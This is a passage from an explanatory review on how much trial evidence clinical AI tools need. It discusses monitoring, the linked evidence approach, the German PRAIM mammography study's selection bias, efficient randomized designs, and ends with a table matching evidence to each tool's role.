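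Abulibdeh and colleagues, who counted the devices linked to registered trials, want tests on representative stored cases before clearance, studies in real workflows around the time of clearance, and outcome trials at several centres afterwards, according to epocrates. This compromise would shorten the delay, but a manufacturer already selling its product has little reason to finish a trial that might produce unfavourable results. The FDA would need to set a deadline and withdraw the product if the manufacturer missed it.

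### Monitoring instead of a trial

Hospitals can monitor the software's performance, such as its accuracy and the number of alerts, or they can monitor patients' health. Fosset and colleagues distinguish both kinds of monitoring from research that estimates the software's effects. A model can stay accurate after clinicians have stopped acting on its alerts, so good performance doesn't mean that patients still benefit. Monitoring patients' health has the same weaknesses as any before-and-after comparison.

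Monitoring is good at catching technical problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a silent run of Google's software on 9,266 cases was enough to reveal an unsuitable threshold before the software affected any woman's care.

Once staff act on the output, even accuracy becomes hard to monitor. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients with infections, of whom 30 would develop sepsis without extra care. If staff ignore the alert, its positive predictive value (PPV) is 30%. If they respond and prevent 15 of those cases, its PPV appears to be 15%. The alert therefore looks less accurate when staff use it to prevent sepsis, and a hospital that judged it by PPV might switch it off. Retraining on these records could also make the model underestimate the risk to similar patients. Researchers call this effect performative prediction.

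Another problem with monitoring autonomous software is that nobody checks its negative results, so missed cases may never enter the data. The FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition partly because the agency had no way to assess each manufacturer's monitoring plan. Fosset and colleagues criticize conventional trials, but they would rely on monitoring alone only for low-risk models that work stably and have performed well in outside tests. They still want trials before hospitals deploy new or high-risk models.

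### When accuracy data are enough

A better argument for skipping a trial is that older trials may already have answered part of the question. Lord, Irwig and Simes made this argument for medical tests in 2006. According to Bossuyt, they held that accuracy studies are enough if a new test is about as sensitive as the old one but safer or more specific. The new test then finds the same kind of patients, and trials have already shown that treatment helps them.

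Agencies that decide which tests to pay for have developed this into the linked evidence approach. *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests* (Merlin, Lehman and colleagues, 2013) describes how to link evidence on a test's accuracy, its effect on clinicians' decisions, and the benefit of the resulting treatment. The approach depends on transferability, the assumption that people who test positive on the new test are essentially the same population as those in the treatment trials.

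Suppose an old test finds 80 of 100 people with a disease, and treatment lowers their risk of death from 20% to 10%, preventing eight deaths. A new test that finds the same 80 people with half as many false alarms will also prevent eight deaths, with less unnecessary treatment, so a trial would add little. But if the new test finds those 80 and 15 more, the benefit to the additional 15 is uncertain. If they resemble the first 80, treatment prevents another 1.5 deaths. If their disease is milder and their untreated risk is only 2%, halving it prevents 0.15 deaths, and side effects might outweigh the benefit.

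Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, ask whether such extra cases carry enough risk to justify treatment, and whether treatment reduces that risk by the same proportion as in other cases. In women with breast cancer, for example, MRI finds spots of cancer that other imaging misses, and surgeons often remove more tissue as a result. Staub and colleagues were not sure that the larger operations help these women, and they recommend randomized trials when such doubts remain.

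IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, meets these conditions when a clinic offers it to people who would otherwise have no examination. Early treatment is known to save sight, and a specialist examines patients before treating them, even if the test finds milder disease than the treatment trials included. The least certain step is whether patients attend the specialist appointment, and a clinic can count how many do.

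AI-supported mammography that finds more cancers does not meet the conditions for going without a randomized trial. Some of the extra cancers found in MASAI may have been overdiagnosed. Treatment trials in women whose cancers were found by older methods can't show how much the women with these extra cancers gain from treatment. Merlin and colleagues report a similar difficulty with MRI screening of women at high risk of breast cancer.

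Evaluators often have trouble applying this approach. Merlin and colleagues reviewed 89 Australian evaluations of medical tests, 96% of which used linked evidence in some form. The evaluators reported problems in 22, most often because they had no reliable reference standard. Assessment bodies in Australia, England, the United States and the Netherlands accept linked evidence, while those in Germany and Sweden mainly look for direct evidence, according to *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*.

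Randomized trials of tests give some support to the stricter view. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic* cites an analysis of many such trials, in which the tests' effects on clinicians' decisions did not correlate with their effects on patients' health. A chain of evidence is therefore most convincing when it is short and researchers have tested each link in similar patients. Decision support is a poor candidate for this approach because its chain includes how clinicians respond to the output.

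### Do advisers need less evidence than triage software?

*The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a tool needs a trial depends on its role. Khan and colleagues consider trials necessary to prove that a model works but make an exception for INTERNIST-1, an early program built from rules that captured a physician's knowledge. It listed possible diagnoses and asked further questions if the results were inconclusive. They argue that it needed no trial because it essentially replaced the literature search a physician would have done. They think triage software does need one, because an error can prevent a patient from getting care.

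Their argument about triage relies on the FDA's broader definition, which includes software that removes images from the queue. A trial of such software is clearly important. But software that only reorders the queue can delay care, sometimes dangerously, without denying it.

The exception for advisers is harder to defend. A literature search gives a physician sources to read and apply, whereas INTERNIST-1 suggested diagnoses for a particular patient. Such suggestions can mislead, as in the trial of 44 physicians with AI training who received advice with planted errors. Replacing a search with a language model can also make decisions worse. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used language models were less likely to name a relevant condition than those who used their normal methods, usually a web search. Physicians would presumably do better, but this also needs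 testing.

Khan and colleagues' reasoning holds for a tool that finds the relevant passage of a guideline and shows it to the physician, who can check it in seconds. For other tools that give advice, the need for a trial depends on how much harm wrong advice could do and how likely the physician is to recognize that it is wrong.

### PRAIM: the best case for observational evidence

PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's breast screening programme, shows how much researchers can learn without randomization. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 461,818 of the 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose for each examination whether to use the AI program Vara MG.

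The program tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for examinations that a radiologist judged normal but the program rated highly suspicious. In those cases, it showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the program. The other 201,079 formed the control group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Relative difference |
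|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gain in detection runs from 5.7% to 30.8%. The adjusted difference in recalls could easily be due to chance.

The adjustment matters so much because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI program, and their choices left the control group with a larger share of the suspicious mammograms. The radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their work list before opening an examination. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI program and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI program lacked a useful zoom function for much of the study. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during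 data collection, called it "severe selection bias" and changed their analysis plan.

For each examination, the researchers estimated the probability that radiologists would use AI, given who the readers were and whether the program had tagged the examination as normal. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. This method is sensible, but it can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. For example, radiologists may have chosen their software according to how worrying an untagged mammogram looked. If they kept the most worrying ones for their usual software, the true gain in detection would be larger than 17.6%, but other habits could have made it smaller.

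Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which they should have found no effect if the adjustment had worked. They found a difference of 0.8% and took this to mean that no bias remained. But the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half as large as the reported gain is still possible.

The evidence from the safety net depends less on comparing groups. Radiologists first judged the mammograms normal, then changed their minds after 1,077 of its warnings, and 204 of these women had cancer. These therefore look like real corrections, although the second reader might have caught some of the cancers anyway.

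PRAIM is good evidence that AI-supported reading can find more cancers in ordinary practice, with 119 radiologists and five makes of machine. It is much weaker evidence about recalls, because the adjustment reversed the result. It also does not establish that women benefit. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was DCIS, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Data on interval cancers were still to come, and any comparison of them will be subject to the same selection bias.

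Some observational designs avoid this bias. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added AI as an extra reader after ordinary double reading and estimated that it found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Because two radiologists had already read each mammogram, the researchers could count the extra cancers without a separate control group. This design can measure added detection, but not the effect on interval cancers or deaths.

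### Cheaper ways to randomize

PRAIM could have randomized at little extra cost. Its software analysed every woman's mammogram, so it could have randomly selected which readers saw the results, much as PRISM's computer does in the United States. Hospitals can also switch a tool on for some days and off for others, as in LungIMPACT. If they can't install it everywhere at once, they can randomize the order in which sites receive it. Cancer and death registries can then supply the outcomes, so researchers don't have to contact each patient.

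Another way to save money is to randomize only the patients for whom the choice of test matters. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, examine trials in which everyone gets both tests and researchers randomize only those with conflicting results. Suppose the tests conflict in 10% of patients, and acting on the new test lowers their rate of bad outcomes from 20% to 10%. The other 90% have a rate of 4% whichever test is used. By the sample-size formula used earlier, an ordinary trial would have to follow about 15,200 people. Randomizing only patients with conflicting results would require testing about 3,900 people and following about 390 of them. This design suits software that can run silently on everyone, but it can't measure how a tool changes a clinician's own reading.

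When software changes, researchers can also reuse data from earlier trials. Nercessian and colleagues propose a design called BRIDGE, in which researchers run the new model on patients from the old model's trial. They reuse data from patients whom both models class as high-risk, and recruit mostly people whom only the new model flags. How much data they can reuse depends on how similar the models are. Of the mammograms that a newer cancer-risk model ranked in its top 5%, an older model for the same task also flagged 46.6%, but a model trained to judge breast density flagged only 2.5%.

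BRIDGE requires the two trials to have similar patients, outcomes and treatment, and clinicians must follow both models equally. The last condition is doubtful for decision support, because clinicians may trust a more accurate model more. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, allow for this by calculating a range for the new model's effect. They assume that, for the same output, a better model never leads to worse outcomes. That could be false if clinicians check a trusted model less carefully. Chen and Oberst recommend including more than one model in a trial, because comparing models with different accuracy can test this assumption.

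Data from an earlier trial help little when a new version of the system does something that wasn't tested in the trial. Suppose the trial alerted staff to patients with risk scores above 50, and the new version alerts them to patients with scores above 40. The trial doesn't show how patients with scores between 40 and 50 respond to an alert. If they make up 5% of all patients, the range of possible overall death rates under the new version is at least 5 percentage points wide, which is too wide to detect most realistic benefits.

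If a developer expects frequent updates, researchers can use an adaptive platform trial, which tests several interventions under one protocol and can add or drop them during the trial. Fosset and colleagues suggest adding new versions of a model as new arms and retiring old ones. Each version needs to be compared with control patients from the same months. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that unvalidated updates could endanger patients, so researchers should run each update silently before showing its output to staff.

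Minor changes to a clinical AI system may not need a new randomized trial. The protocol in *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* keeps the language model and its instructions fixed but allows bug fixes and interface changes. Engineers log the date and purpose of each change so readers can see what the trial tested.

### Matching the evidence to the role

The table lists the minimum evidence that seems sufficient before routine use. This minimum is a judgement based on the arguments above, not a standard that any regulator applies, and local conditions could justify asking for more.

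| Role of the tool | Worst likely error | Least sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finds reference material for a clinician to read | The clinician relies on a wrong or outdated source | Accuracy tests and a small study with intended users |
| Advises on diagnosis or treatment | The clinician gives up a right decision for a wrong one | Randomized trial of clinicians with and without the tool that counts induced errors, with patient outcomes if mistakes could cause serious harm |
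| Sends an extra alert while normal reading continues | The team treats the absence of an alert as a negative result | Accuracy in local patients, existing proof that earlier treatment helps, and measured time to treatment |
| Reorders a shared queue | A missed urgent patient waits longer | The same, plus an estimate of delays to unflagged patients, and a trial randomized by day or night if those delays could be dangerous |
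| Removes one of two readings | The remaining reader misses a cancer | Randomized non-inferiority trial with interval cancers as the endpoint |
| Removes every human reading | Nobody looks at the scan of a patient with serious disease | Randomized trial that follows everyone the software cleared |
| Gives an autonomous test to people who would otherwise have none | A person with disease is falsely reassured | Prospective accuracy study in the intended clinics, proof that treatment helps the same kind of patients, and a count of those who attend follow-up |
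| Replaces a clinician's test or treatment decision | The same harmful mistake affects many patients before anyone notices | Randomized trial against current care, with patient outcomes |
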